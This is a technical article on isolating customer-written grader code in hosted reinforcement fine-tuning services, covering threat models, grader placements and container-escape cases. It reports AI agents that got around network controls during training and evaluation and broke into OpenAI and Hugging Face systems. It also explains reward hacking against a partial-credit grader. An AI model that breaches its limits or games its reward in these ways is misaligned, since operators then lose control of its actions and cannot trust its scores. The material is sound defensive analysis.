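# Running customer-supplied grader code in reinforcement fine-tuning services

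## How a reinforcement fine-tuning job uses a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on a particular task. The model answers each prompt several times, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI and Microsoft have both sold RFT as a hosted service, in which the customer supplies the prompts and the grader and the provider supplies the model, machines and algorithm.

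A grader can be as simple as a test for one word, but customers may also write it as a Python program. The provider then has to run untrusted code, often thousands of times, during a job that also uses the model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and the provider of a proprietary model keeps them secret. Whether this is safe depends on what the grader receives, what it must return to the job, and how close the code runs to the weights.

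### The training loop

A job starts with two files of prompts, one for training and one (the validation set) for measuring progress on prompts outside the training file. Each row can include extra fields for the grader. In a minimal example from Microsoft (2026), a row contains the question "What is the capital of France?" and a field named `reference_answer` with the value "Paris". In RFT, the grader reads this answer from outside the conversation, whereas supervised fine-tuning would include it in the conversation as the reply for the model to imitate.

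According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them and applies a policy-gradient update. It repeats this until the training data runs out or the customer stops the job.

A policy gradient is a rule for turning scores into changes of the weights. OpenAI does not say which variant it uses, but a common textbook version goes as follows. Take one prompt x and n sampled answers y₁ … yₙ with scores r₁ … rₙ, and let r̄ be their average. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The update moves the weights in the direction

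(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change of weights that would make answer yᵢ more likely. Suppose four answers score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.375, so the update pushes the first answer up with a factor of 0.625 and the second up with 0.125, and pushes the two failures down with 0.375 each. If all four had scored the same, every factor would be zero and the prompt would teach the model nothing. That fits OpenAI's advice that RFT is useless on a task where the model already scores the minimum or the maximum.

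The update needs only one number per answer from the grader. At each validation step, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model at that point, and keeps the three with the highest average validation scores from the grader.

### Which machines need the weights

The training loop has three components. A rollout worker generates rollouts, which are sampled attempts at a task, including any calls the model makes to outside tools. The grader runner executes the grader on the rollouts and returns scores. The trainer uses the scores to update the model's weights.

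OpenAI does not publish how it divides these jobs among machines, so the location of the weights must be partly inferred. The guide reports separate times for sampling and training, and equates training with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change. Both operations require the weights, so rollout workers need a current copy and the trainer needs the copy it changes. The same machines may do both in a small system, but larger systems often use separate machines, and the trainer then has to send updated weights to the rollout workers as training goes on.

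The grader runner takes the text of an answer and a row of the dataset, and returns a number. The algorithm does not require the machine that runs customer code to hold the model's weights or be able to read them.

OpenAI says it runs its simplest graders "local to the training loop" and Python graders in "a remote sandbox". A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts what a program can read, write and connect to, and what resources it can use. The word "remote" suggests a separate machine or service, but OpenAI does not say what kind of boundary separates the sandbox from the training loop.

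### Types of grader

OpenAI's *Graders* documents every grader type in the table below except the endpoint grader, which Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes. Microsoft offers RFT through Foundry, its cloud platform for AI models, where the endpoint grader was in private preview in June 2026.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Tests whether the answer equals or contains a reference string, and returns 0 or 1 | Local to OpenAI's training loop |
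| Text similarity | Measures closeness to a reference text, for example by fuzzy matching or by BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation | Local to OpenAI's training loop |
| Model | Puts the answer into a prompt for a second language model, which replies with a number | The provider's own models |
| Python | Calls a function that the customer wrote | OpenAI's remote sandbox |
| Endpoint | Sends the answer over HTTP to a web server | The customer's server |
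| Combined | Puts the scores of several graders into a formula | Not published |

The grader types differ in how much of the customer's logic the provider has to execute. For a string check, the customer chooses an operation from a short list and fills in the text to compare. A combined grader uses a formula the customer writes, but OpenAI limits the formula to five arithmetic operators and eight functions, such as `min` and `sqrt`. Only the Python grader requires the provider to run a general-purpose program.

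In an example of a combined grader from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. A string check compares the verdict with the correct one, a model grader rates the explanation from 0 to 1, and the formula weights the two scores equally. An answer with the correct verdict and an explanation rated 0.75 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

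Many tasks don't need uploaded code. Microsoft advises using the simplest grader that works, and preferring string matching over Python when the right answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. The advice is meant to improve training quality, but it also helps security, because a job with only a string check leaves the provider no customer code to isolate.

### What a Python grader receives and returns

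Both companies require the same thing of a Python grader: a function named `grade` that takes two arguments, `sample` and `item`, and returns a number. `sample` contains the model's output. Its main field is `output_text`, the answer as a string, and there are further fields for structured output, tool calls and audio. `item` contains the extra fields from the row of the dataset. A minimal grader for the question about France could look like this:

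```python
def grade(sample, item):
    answer = sample["output_text"].strip().lower()
    reference = item["reference_answer"].lower()
    if answer == reference:
        return 1.0
    if reference in answer:
        return 0.5
    return 0.0
```

The function returns 1.0 for the answer "Paris" and 0.0 for "Lyon". It returns 0.5 for "The capital of France is Paris." because the reference appears inside a longer string. This partial credit follows OpenAI's advice to produce a smooth score, so that the algorithm can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

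It also opens a loophole, because "Paris, Lyon, Marseille or Nice" earns 0.5 too. When the model is unsure, listing several candidates is safer than guessing one, so training may well push it toward lists. This is reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Because training in effect searches for whatever the grader rewards, the grader runner has to treat the model's answers as untrusted, just like the customer's code.

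If the function raises an exception or returns something other than a valid number, OpenAI records a grade of 0. A grader can therefore fail on some answers without stopping the job.

Grader code also runs outside the training loop. OpenAI's interface lets a customer validate a grader, or run it once on a made-up answer, before creating a job, and the company's evaluation product used the same graders. A provider that copies this design will run code for customers who have not started a training job. The grader runner could naturally be a separate service that the trainer calls like any other client, though OpenAI does not confirm that it works this way.

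### One training step in numbers

OpenAI's guide reproduces a metrics record from a real job at step 10 of 20, time-stamped 8 May 2025. The grader was a language model, GPT-4o. A Python grader is called at the same point in the training loop, so the record shows roughly how often a provider would have to call customer code, but not how long each call would take.

The record does not include the number of answers graded, but it can be calculated from the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) that the grader read. The grader read 120,741 tokens for the training answers, at an average of 241 per call, which makes 501 calls. It read 4,820 tokens for the validation answers at the same average, which makes 20 calls. If all twenty steps were like this one, the job would have called its grader about 10,000 times for training answers alone.

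Two other averages in the record are consistent only with 510 training answers, so nine answers apparently never reached the grader. The 501 graded answers earned 224 points in total, but the overall average implies 215 points across all 510. The missing nine would therefore account for −9 points, or −1 each if the system treated them alike. OpenAI does not explain this, and this interpretation may be wrong. But any provider has to decide how to count an answer that has no score, and that choice directly affects the model's weights.

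The record also shows where the time went:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Sampling the training answers | 227 |
| Training (backpropagation) | 402 |
| Evaluation on the validation set | 102 |
| Whole step | 732 |

The first three entries account for all but about half a second of the total, and grading has no entry of its own. Each grader call on a training answer took 2.69 seconds on average, so the 501 calls took roughly 1,350 seconds in total. That is nearly twice the length of the whole step, so the calls must have overlapped. OpenAI confirms that it runs graders in parallel up to a limit, but does not say what the limit is. If the calls were spread over the whole step, about two were running at once on average. However, the update has to wait for scores, so grading probably took place within the 227 seconds of sampling. That would mean about six calls were running at once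 on average, and probably more at the peak, because the grader cannot score an answer until the model has finished writing it.

To run a Python grader in a fresh sandbox for every answer, a provider has to create around 500 sandboxes per step, several at a time, for a job of this modest size. If each took one second to start, that would add over eight minutes of work per step, and running them in parallel would only partly reduce the delay. The provider could instead reuse each sandbox for many answers, but then one call can leave something behind for the next.

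### Who can still start a job

OpenAI is closing the service that these documents describe. It had opened RFT to verified organisations in 2025 after an alpha programme, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* announced, with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, as the model to train. The guide still named o4-mini as the only supported model in June 2026. By then the wind-down had begun, and it covers all self-serve fine-tuning:

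- On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run fine-tuning before.
- On 2 July 2026 it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to create a new job.

RFT probably ended sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed o4-mini and its fine-tuning version for shutdown on 23 October. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead. It still described the creation of fine-tuning jobs as restricted but not yet closed, so active customers can presumably keep fine-tuning other models by other methods until January. But o4-mini was the only public RFT model, so very likely nobody can start a new RFT job through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI has not said this explicitly, and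 its public documentation would not show a private arrangement with a large customer.

Microsoft's version has lasted longer. In April 2026 Microsoft was still expanding it, and o4-mini training was available from 13 cloud regions. In June it listed RFT as generally available for o4-mini and by invitation only for the larger GPT-5. Under the retirement schedule it published that month, Microsoft will retire the o4-mini base model on 16 October 2026 but let existing customers keep training it until at least 16 April 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will stay in service until 16 October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires. Microsoft defines existing customers by subscription, so a new subscription does not qualify, even within a company that already uses the model. GPT-5's base model retires on 6 February 2027, and under Microsoft's general rule training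 on it should continue at least until then.

If Microsoft has kept to that schedule, in December 2026 established Foundry customers can still run RFT on o4-mini, invited customers can run it on GPT-5, and new customers without an invitation can do neither. OpenAI's documentation is still a useful guide to what those customers are running, because Foundry's Python grader takes the same `grade(sample, item)` function as OpenAI's and offers the same versions of the same sixteen third-party packages. This suggests that the two sandboxes have a common origin, although neither company describes how it built its sandbox.

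## What the isolation must protect, and from whom

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes a threat model for its graders, which would describe who might attack them, what the attackers might want and what defenses they would face. An outsider can work out most of such a model from the documented interface, general security engineering and break-ins at other companies that run customers' code.

### What an attacker could want

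The most valuable asset is the base weights, meaning the model before any customer has trained it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes how to protect weights and counts customer fine-tuning among the settings that need this protection. A thief who copies the weights needs little more than computers to run the model without the provider's restrictions or monitoring. Every customer's job starts from the same base model, so a thief who steals the weights through one small job gets the whole model.

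Each job also produces updated weights. RAND warns that a security team may not know about extra copies of weights, such as leftover training checkpoints, or may guard them less well than the original. An RFT service makes such copies at every validation step.

Other tenants, the customers who share the provider's machines, have their own confidential information. Their datasets may hold medical records or contracts, and their graders may contain expert knowledge about what makes an answer good.

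The provider's credentials are the keys and passwords that its machines use to identify themselves to one another, and their value depends on what they give access to. The provider's training code contains methods that competitors may lack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to such methods, some of which can be explained in a brief conversation or a short written description.

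Limits on outgoing traffic help protect large model weights but do almost nothing for keys, which are much smaller. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. At one megabyte per second, leaking one terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives the provider time to notice, while leaking a two-kilobyte key would take two milliseconds. Other weights may take less time to leak. OpenAI does not publish the size of o4-mini, which may be well under a terabyte, and a provider that stores only the changes to a base model would have even smaller files.

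An attacker could sabotage training by changing the scores. In the earlier example, four answers score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If an attacker swaps the first and last scores, the average is still 0.375, but the update now pushes the best answer down with a factor of 0.375 and a worthless one up with a factor of 0.625. Over a whole job, such swaps would train the customer's model to fail. The customer would see the average score fall, but could mistake that for an ordinary training failure. RAND's framework doesn't address this attack, because it covers the theft of weights and leaves their integrity out of scope.

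Finally, the isolation must protect the provider's compute. An intruder can use the provider's machines to attack somebody else or to mine cryptocurrency. RAND records such mining in attacks on Ray, a framework for running AI workloads.

### Who could attack

Most attackers must first find a way to run code on the target's machines, which RAND's catalogue treats as a whole category of attack. A customer with an account can do this by submitting a Python grader. To reach the provider's other systems, a hostile customer would still have to get past the sandbox, and then the network rules and permissions that separate those systems from the grader runner.

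An outsider with a stolen account can run the same code as a customer, see the victim's data and graders, and use the victim's trained models. Working credentials are not hard to find. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026 one of its AI agents found 14 in a single public dataset, all belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Some outsiders don't need a login to run code in a sandbox. A customer of the cloud platform Modal had set up an interface that let anyone run code in its sandbox, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI's models used it to launch attacks that same month. Modal's technology chief said that the platform itself "wasn't compromised". So the isolation held, but the models could still use the sandbox as a base for attacks.

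Hostile code can also arrive in a third-party package. RAND cites a case in which attackers replaced one component of the test releases of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious package that extracted data from the machines that installed it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. OpenAI fixes the versions of the packages that graders can import, which keeps out a newly poisoned release. But if one of the fixed versions were malicious, it could run in many customers' sandboxes and read their answers and dataset rows. On a rollout worker, the same package would already be on a machine that holds the weights, and the grader's sandbox would not protect them.

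The model being trained starts with the least access. It produces text, which can do harm only if the grader mishandles it, for instance by executing code the model wrote. Still, OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a reason to count the model among the possible attackers. During a training run in May, an agent that needed files from the internet, which it could not access, tried to break into an internal server for software packages, one of the few systems it could reach. That attempt failed, but later ones succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under evaluation in July got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes this to the models trying to solve their assigned tasks. Those models had a command line and other tools,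 whereas a model that only writes answers for a grader has far fewer ways to attack.

The next table lists the boundaries that remain between each attacker and each asset. "Internal controls" are the network rules and permissions behind the sandbox.

| | Hostile customer | Outsider in a stolen account | Tampered package in the grader sandbox | Model being trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts with** | Code in a sandbox | Code in a sandbox, and the victim's data, graders and trained models | Code in many customers' sandboxes | Text that the grader reads |
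| **Base weights, credentials, training code** | Sandbox, internal controls | Sandbox, internal controls | Sandbox, internal controls | Grader code, sandbox, internal controls |
| **Updated weights** | Sandbox, internal controls | None against using the victim's model; sandbox and internal controls against copying it | Sandbox, internal controls | Grader code, sandbox, internal controls |
| **Other customers' data and graders** | Sandbox | None for the victim's; sandbox for everyone else's | Only a block on outgoing traffic | Grader code, sandbox |
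| **Scores** | Sandbox, for other customers' jobs | None for the victim's jobs; sandbox for everyone else's | None in graders that import it | Grader code |
| **Compute** | Resource and network limits | Resource and network limits | Resource and network limits | Grader code, resource and network limits |

### How capable an attacker to plan for

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

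| Tier | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
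| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND describes a security level for each tier, from SL1 to SL5. At SL3, any code with access to the weights should provide only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible, all of it highly trusted. A customer's grader is untrusted outside code, so a provider aiming for SL3 has to keep graders away from the weights altogether. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security and SL4 requires four, so a sandbox alone is not enough for either.

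The tiers probably understate the danger to an RFT service. RAND's attackers up to OC3, apart from insiders, start with no access to the organisation, whereas a customer starts with code running on the provider's machines. The tiers also measure effort in human labour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published that same month and kept the 2024 definitions unchanged. A provider that plans only for what one person could do in a few weeks may badly underestimate what one person could do with a capable AI agent.

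### Why graders need no weights

The best argument for strict isolation comes from the grader interface. A Python grader uses only an answer and a dataset row, so a provider can block all access to the model weights without breaking any legitimate grader.

It also adds little delay. In the job whose metrics OpenAI published, the grader read about half a megabyte of text in total for one step's training answers, which a data-centre network can carry in a fraction of a second.

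Some graders need more than a short text, but they still don't need the weights. A grader that uses a second model to judge answers can call it through an interface that returns only text. A grader that rewards well-calibrated confidence needs the probability that the model gave to its answer, which the rollout worker can send as a number. The most awkward case is a task in which the model edits files or runs commands, because the grader may have to inspect the result. Those files belong in a sandbox for the model's tools, which doesn't need the weights either.

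A typical grader also does not need a GPU, the kind of processor that runs large models. OpenAI's published limits for Python graders cover processor cores, memory and disk but do not mention GPUs, and the available packages include no deep-learning framework. This suggests that ordinary servers are enough.

Leaving GPUs out of grader hosts also removes a known weakness. Cloud services often run customers' programs in containers, which are isolated from one another but share the host's operating system. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA software that connects containers to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container take full control of the host. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz estimated that it affected 37% of cloud environments and put other customers' data and models on the same hardware at risk. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw, but a grader host without GPUs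 doesn't need that software at all.

### How a nearby system becomes a route

A grader that doesn't need the weights may still run close to them. If it shares a host or an internal network with a rollout worker, an attacker may be able to get from the grader to the worker. Published cases from AI hosting platforms show how far customers' code can get. Isolation was harder for those platforms than it is for an RFT provider, because their customers' code was the model itself and had to run beside the weights.

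Hugging Face let users upload a model and try it on the company's machines. Some model formats can contain code that runs when the file loads. In 2024 Wiz reported that its researchers had used a model containing such code to obtain secrets of the cluster that ran the service, which could have given them access to other customers' private models.

The researchers also examined Hugging Face's hosting for customers' applications. The running applications were well confined, but the machines that built them were not, which let the researchers read and overwrite other customers' application images in a shared store. Wiz recommended keeping customers' code away from the host's cloud credentials and requiring authentication for internal stores. It also worked with Hugging Face to mitigate the problems. An RFT service could make the same mistake if it ran graders in a strict sandbox during training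 but in a looser one when customers validate them beforehand.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers using Replicate, another hosting platform, reached a queue of many customers' requests and results without escaping their container. The container had no special rights on its host and no credentials for the cluster, but it shared a network with a neighbouring container, which gave them access to the queue. They showed that they could read a request and alter its result. If an RFT provider sends answers and scores through a shared queue, the same weakness would let one customer rewrite another's scores. Replicate promptly fixed the problem after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and Wiz said that no customer data had been compromised.

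SAP AI Core may be the closest parallel to running a grader, because it ran customers' code as part of a training job. SC Media reported that Wiz's researchers got past the traffic controls around their job and into SAP's internal network.

Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho showed at the Black Hat security conference in 2025 what can follow a sandbox escape, in which a program gains access outside the environment that confines it. They used an earlier flaw in the same NVIDIA software, since fixed, to get out of containers at two companies. At Replicate, the host held a password for the central queue, which gave them another route to the same kind of customer data. At DigitalOcean, it held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave them access to customers' secrets, source code and models. How much the flaw exposed depended on what each company had left on the host.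 The researchers concluded that containers "should not be a sole security barrier".

The July 2026 intrusion was a real attack that followed a similar path. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces it to a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing worker. The intruder then took over the host, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI is putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk research workloads and restricting or replacing the services those workloads can reach.

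### What one escape would expose

If an attacker escapes from a grader sandbox and takes full control of the machine underneath, the damage depends on where the provider has put that machine. The table compares three arrangements, with entries inferred from the cases above and from general security engineering. A "separate account" is a cloud account used only for grading, whose machines have no rights over the provider's other systems unless someone grants them.

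| Asset | Same host as a rollout worker | Separate host, same internal network | Separate host in a separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Exposed at once, in memory or on disk | Exposed if the host holds a useful credential or can reach a vulnerable service | Out of reach unless a permission or network link crosses the accounts |
| Updated weights | Exposed for every job on the host | Exposed if the host can read checkpoint storage | Out of reach unless a permission or network link crosses the accounts |
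| Other customers' data and graders | Exposed for every job on the host | Exposed for every customer whose graders use the host, and for more if it can read a shared queue | Exposed for every customer whose graders use the host |
| Credentials and training code | The rollout worker's credentials and code | The grader host's credentials, which may open the whole cluster | Credentials for the grading account only |
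| Scores | Open to falsification for every job graded there | Open to falsification for every job graded there | Open to falsification for every job graded there |
| Compute | GPUs and ordinary processors | The host's processors, and possibly the cluster's | The host's processors, and possibly the rest of the grading account |

On a shared host, an attacker might not need to escape the sandbox. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read another's data from GPU memory, possibly including model weights.

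A separate account helps only as long as its permissions stay narrow. The Hacker News (2026) reported a weakness in the network isolation of an Amazon code sandbox. The role assigned to the sandbox determined what an attacker could extract, and a careless customer could give the sandbox a role with access to sensitive data.

Customers who share a grader host are still exposed to an attacker on that host, even if it has narrow permissions and is kept away from the weights. Suppose the host serves ten customers, each with a job like the one in OpenAI's metrics record, which graded 501 training answers in a 732-second step. An attacker who went unnoticed for an hour could read about 25,000 answers and their dataset rows, and falsify every answer's score. To prevent that, the provider has to separate the customers from one another, for example by giving each its own grader host.

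## Choosing where the grader code runs

A provider that runs graders on separate hosts is still running untrusted code, but it can instead have customers run their own graders. RFT services have run grader code in four places: the provider's sandbox, a function in the customer's cloud account, a web server the customer operates, and a training loop on the customer's machine that calls the provider's GPUs.

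Moving the grader code out of the provider's systems removes the danger of an escape inside them. But the model's answers then leave the provider, and the two companies' machines have to communicate during training. How much this matters depends on the path an answer takes. Suppose the model answers "Paris" to the earlier question about France.

### The provider's sandbox

When a Python grader runs at OpenAI or Microsoft, the model's answer stays inside the provider's systems. The rollout worker passes "Paris" to the grader runner, which calls `grade(sample, item)` in the sandbox and sends the resulting score of 1.0 to the trainer. These hand-offs between machines are inferred from the interface.

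Google offers the same placement for its Gemini models. Its tuning service supports only Gemini 3.5 Flash for reinforcement learning, through a beta version of the interface. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the customer writes a function named `evaluate`, which takes the dataset row and the answer. A grader for the question about France could look like this:

```python
def evaluate(example, response):
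    answer = response["parts"][0]["text"].strip()
    if answer == example["references"]["answer"]:
        return 1.0
    return -1.0
```

Google runs this code in a sandbox without internet access and clips the result to between −1 and 1. It also runs string matching and model graders, which it calls "autoraters", on its own side. Only Gemini rewards that use Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting web applications, run on the customer's side.

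Fireworks AI, which trains and serves mostly open-weight models, ran customers' graders, which it called evaluators, until 2026. *Evaluators* describes a function that compares the model's answer with any reference data and returns a score from 0 to 1. Customers tested the evaluator on their own computers, and the test command registered it with Fireworks along with the dataset. Fireworks suggested evaluators that run generated code or call outside services, so the environment where it ran them presumably had some network access. Fireworks also stored the keys that evaluators needed for those services.

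When the grader runs on the provider's machines, hostile code puts the provider and its other customers at risk, and the customer has to give the provider the grader's source code. However, answers and dataset rows don't have to leave the provider's systems, and the customer doesn't have to maintain a server.

That convenience was the deciding factor for Langfuse, a company whose service records and scores the output of AI applications. Langfuse does not offer RFT, but it also has to run customers' untrusted scoring functions on shared infrastructure. Tobias (2026) explains in *Designing the runtime for Langfuse code evaluators* that the company considered calling servers that customers run themselves, but rejected the idea because every customer would have had to operate a service that can handle hundreds of requests per second. It also decided against running the code inside its own processes,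 where a single bug could have exposed its credentials and other customers' data to an attacker.

Langfuse runs evaluators on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short functions, and keeps the functions in its own cloud account. A few days after the launch, a security researcher reported that an evaluator could read database credentials from its environment. The environment contained no database credentials, but Lambda automatically gives each function temporary credentials for its role, the set of permissions it runs with. Within hours, somebody had extracted those credentials and was trying them from outside. AWS denied every request because the role could do little more than write logs.

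### A function in the customer's cloud account

Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted AI models, also uses Lambda for graders, but there the customer can supply a function from the customer's own account. Once the model has answered "Paris", Bedrock calls the function with a list. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* specifies the format, here with the example about France:

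```json
[{
  "id": "france-1",
  "messages": [ ... ],
  "metadata": {"reference_answer": "Paris"}
}]
```

`messages` contains the conversation, which ends with the model's answer, and `metadata` contains the customer's extra fields. The function has to return a list too:

```json
[{
  "id": "france-1",
  "aggregate_reward_score": 1.0,
  "metrics_list": [
    {"name": "exact_match", "value": 1.0, "type": "Reward"}
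  ]
}]
```

The trainer presumably receives the aggregate score, while `metrics_list` lists its components, each with the type `Reward` or `Metric`. Since every entry has an `id`, one call could include several answers, although the AWS example contains only one.

Bedrock needs the customer's permission to make this call. The customer adds it to the role that Bedrock already uses for the fine-tuning job:

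```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["lambda:InvokeFunction"],
  "Resource": ["arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111122223333:function:france-grader"]
}
```

This version names one function in one region and one account. The sample policy in AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* has asterisks for the region and account number, so it matches any function with the right name, even in someone else's account. That account's owner would also have to allow the call, but filling in both fields is still an easy improvement.

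A Lambda function stops after 3 seconds by default, and the customer can raise the limit to 15 minutes. The default is too short for many graders that call a second model. In OpenAI's metrics record, where GPT-4o did the grading, the average call took 2.69 seconds, so a 3-second limit would probably have cut off many of the 501 calls.

Bedrock's console also has templates for common graders, such as checks of mathematical answers or formatting. If a customer chooses a language model as the judge, the console creates a Lambda function for that too.

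Google's Cloud Run reward works in a similar way. Google sends the function an HTTP POST request with this body:

```json
{
  "example": {
    "contents": [ ... ],
    "references": {"answer": "Paris"}
  },
  "response": {"parts": [{"text": "Paris"}]},
  "metadata": {"step": 7, "tuning_job_id": 1234}
}
```

The service returns `{"reward": 1.0}` and may add a string named `user_requested_aux_info` for debugging. Google clips this reward to the same range as the others. The customer has to let the account of Google's fine-tuning service invoke the Cloud Run service, for example by granting that account the role `roles/run.invoker`. At both companies, the permission belongs to a named identity, so the customer doesn't have to give the provider a password for the grader.

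The number of calls can be large. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* generates 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, so each step needs 512 rewards. With a training file of 320 prompts, its fifteen passes through the data would need 76,800 rewards, plus those for validation. The customer pays for this computing and must keep the function available for a job that may run for days.

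#### Who carries the risk

A hostile grader in this placement mainly endangers the account of the customer who wrote it. Amazon and Google still run the code on their hardware, but outside the training job, in services built to run anyone's programs. Offering RFT adds little to the risk those services already carry. Neither company gives this as its reason for the design. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) promotes a managed service that spares customers complex pipelines and specialised infrastructure.

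Only the model's answer and its dataset row leave the training service. The customer supplied the row, so the answer is the only new information. Google lets the customer shorten the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern that can extract, for instance, only the text between two tags. Google applies the pattern before it calls the grader, so any reasoning the model wrote outside the tags stays in the training service.

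Customers can also keep information from the provider. A dataset row could contain only an identifier, which the function uses to look up the reference answer in the customer's database. A grader in Google's sandbox could not do that because it has no internet access.

The customer's function becomes a new target because it takes untrusted text from the model and runs with permissions in the customer's account. If the function pastes an answer into a database query, for example, a suitably worded answer could change the query. The damage then depends on what the function's role permits, as it did at Langfuse. For graders that call a second model, AWS's sample policy allows the function to invoke every foundation model on Bedrock in any region. Anyone who stole those credentials could run up a large bill. If the grader needs only one model, the role should allow only that model.

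Google's combined rewards offer a partial safeguard against a function that an intruder has taken over. The total is a weighted average of several rewards, which may run in different places:

total = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here rᵢ is a reward between −1 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose Google's string match has a weight of 3 and a Cloud Run function has a weight of 1. An answer that earns 1 from the string match and −0.2 from the function gets (3 × 1 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.7. An intruder who controls the function can shift the total by at most 0.5, but that is enough to decide which answers training favours whenever the string match gives them all the same score.

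### An endpoint on the customer's server

An endpoint grader can run anywhere that the provider can reach over HTTP. Microsoft's *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to its private preview, specifies a request with three fields:

```json
{
  "sample": { ... },
  "item": { ... },
  "trace_id": "trace_1a2b3c"
}
```

`sample` and `item` match a Python grader's arguments, except that `item` is the whole dataset row. `trace_id` identifies the rollout. For the answer "Paris", the server would return `{"score": 1.0}`. Microsoft sets these conditions:

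| Property | Microsoft's preview |
|---|---|
| Maximum input | 1 MB |
| Longest wait for a score | 10 minutes |
| If a call fails for any reason | Up to three retries, after which Microsoft discards the rollout |
| Capacity the server should have | 50 requests per second, though actual traffic may be lower |
| Authentication | By key only, in a header that the customer may leave out |

At 50 requests per second, Microsoft could send out the 501 answers from OpenAI's metrics record in ten seconds. If each took 2.69 seconds to grade, the server would be grading about 135 at once. That is a serious load for a small team's server, and a reason Langfuse spared its customers this work.

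An overloaded server also delays and distorts training. If each attempt fails only after the full 10 minutes, an unresponsive server can hold up a rollout for 40 minutes. When a Python grader fails, OpenAI scores the rollout 0. Discarding the rollout has a different effect. In the earlier example, four answers scored 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the server fails on the best answer and that rollout is discarded, the other three average about 0.17. Under the textbook rule, the update pushes the second-best answer up with a factor of 0.33 instead of 0.125. An attacker who can make the server fail on selected answers could therefore steer the model without forging a score.

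#### Tools behind endpoints

Endpoints matter most for agents, models that use tools over many steps. OpenAI tested a fine-tuning service for agents under the name Agent RFT. Hang and Zhou (2025), two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, described how it works in their talk *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The model calls tools on the customer's servers through public web addresses, and after each rollout the service calls the customer's reward endpoint. Each tool call includes an identifier unique to its rollout, which the customer's systems can use to collect everything the model did and grade the whole attempt. According to Hang and Zhou, this was the first time OpenAI had let models interact with the outside world during training.

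InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* reports an example from a later presentation, in which a model had to find material in a large collection of financial documents. The model used search, listing and file-reading tools behind endpoints, with a limit on the number of calls. In such a job, the model's queries go to the customer, and the contents of the customer's documents go to the provider.

The customer bears the risk of hostile code in this placement, including code or commands that the model produces. The customer therefore has to build the isolation that the provider supplies for an ordinary Python grader. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used Agent RFT to improve how Devin chooses which files to edit. It built a separate virtual machine for each rollout, which contained the codebase, ran the model's commands and graded the final answer, so commands from one rollout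 could not interfere with another.

The model also tries out different actions during training. One of the four tools in Microsoft's sample configuration is `delete_by_id`, and a model that is still learning may well call it on the wrong record. Such tools should work on a disposable copy of the data during training.

#### Keys in the provider's hands

Because Microsoft's preview supports only keys, the provider must store a working credential for the customer's server. Anyone who steals the key can call the grader, and can also use the tools if the same key protects them. Microsoft requires the tool addresses and headers in the job to match those in the dataset file, so a key for the tools may also be in the training data. The grader receives the whole dataset row, so that key may reach another server too. Customers can limit the damage by creating separate keys for each job and revoking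 them when the job ends.

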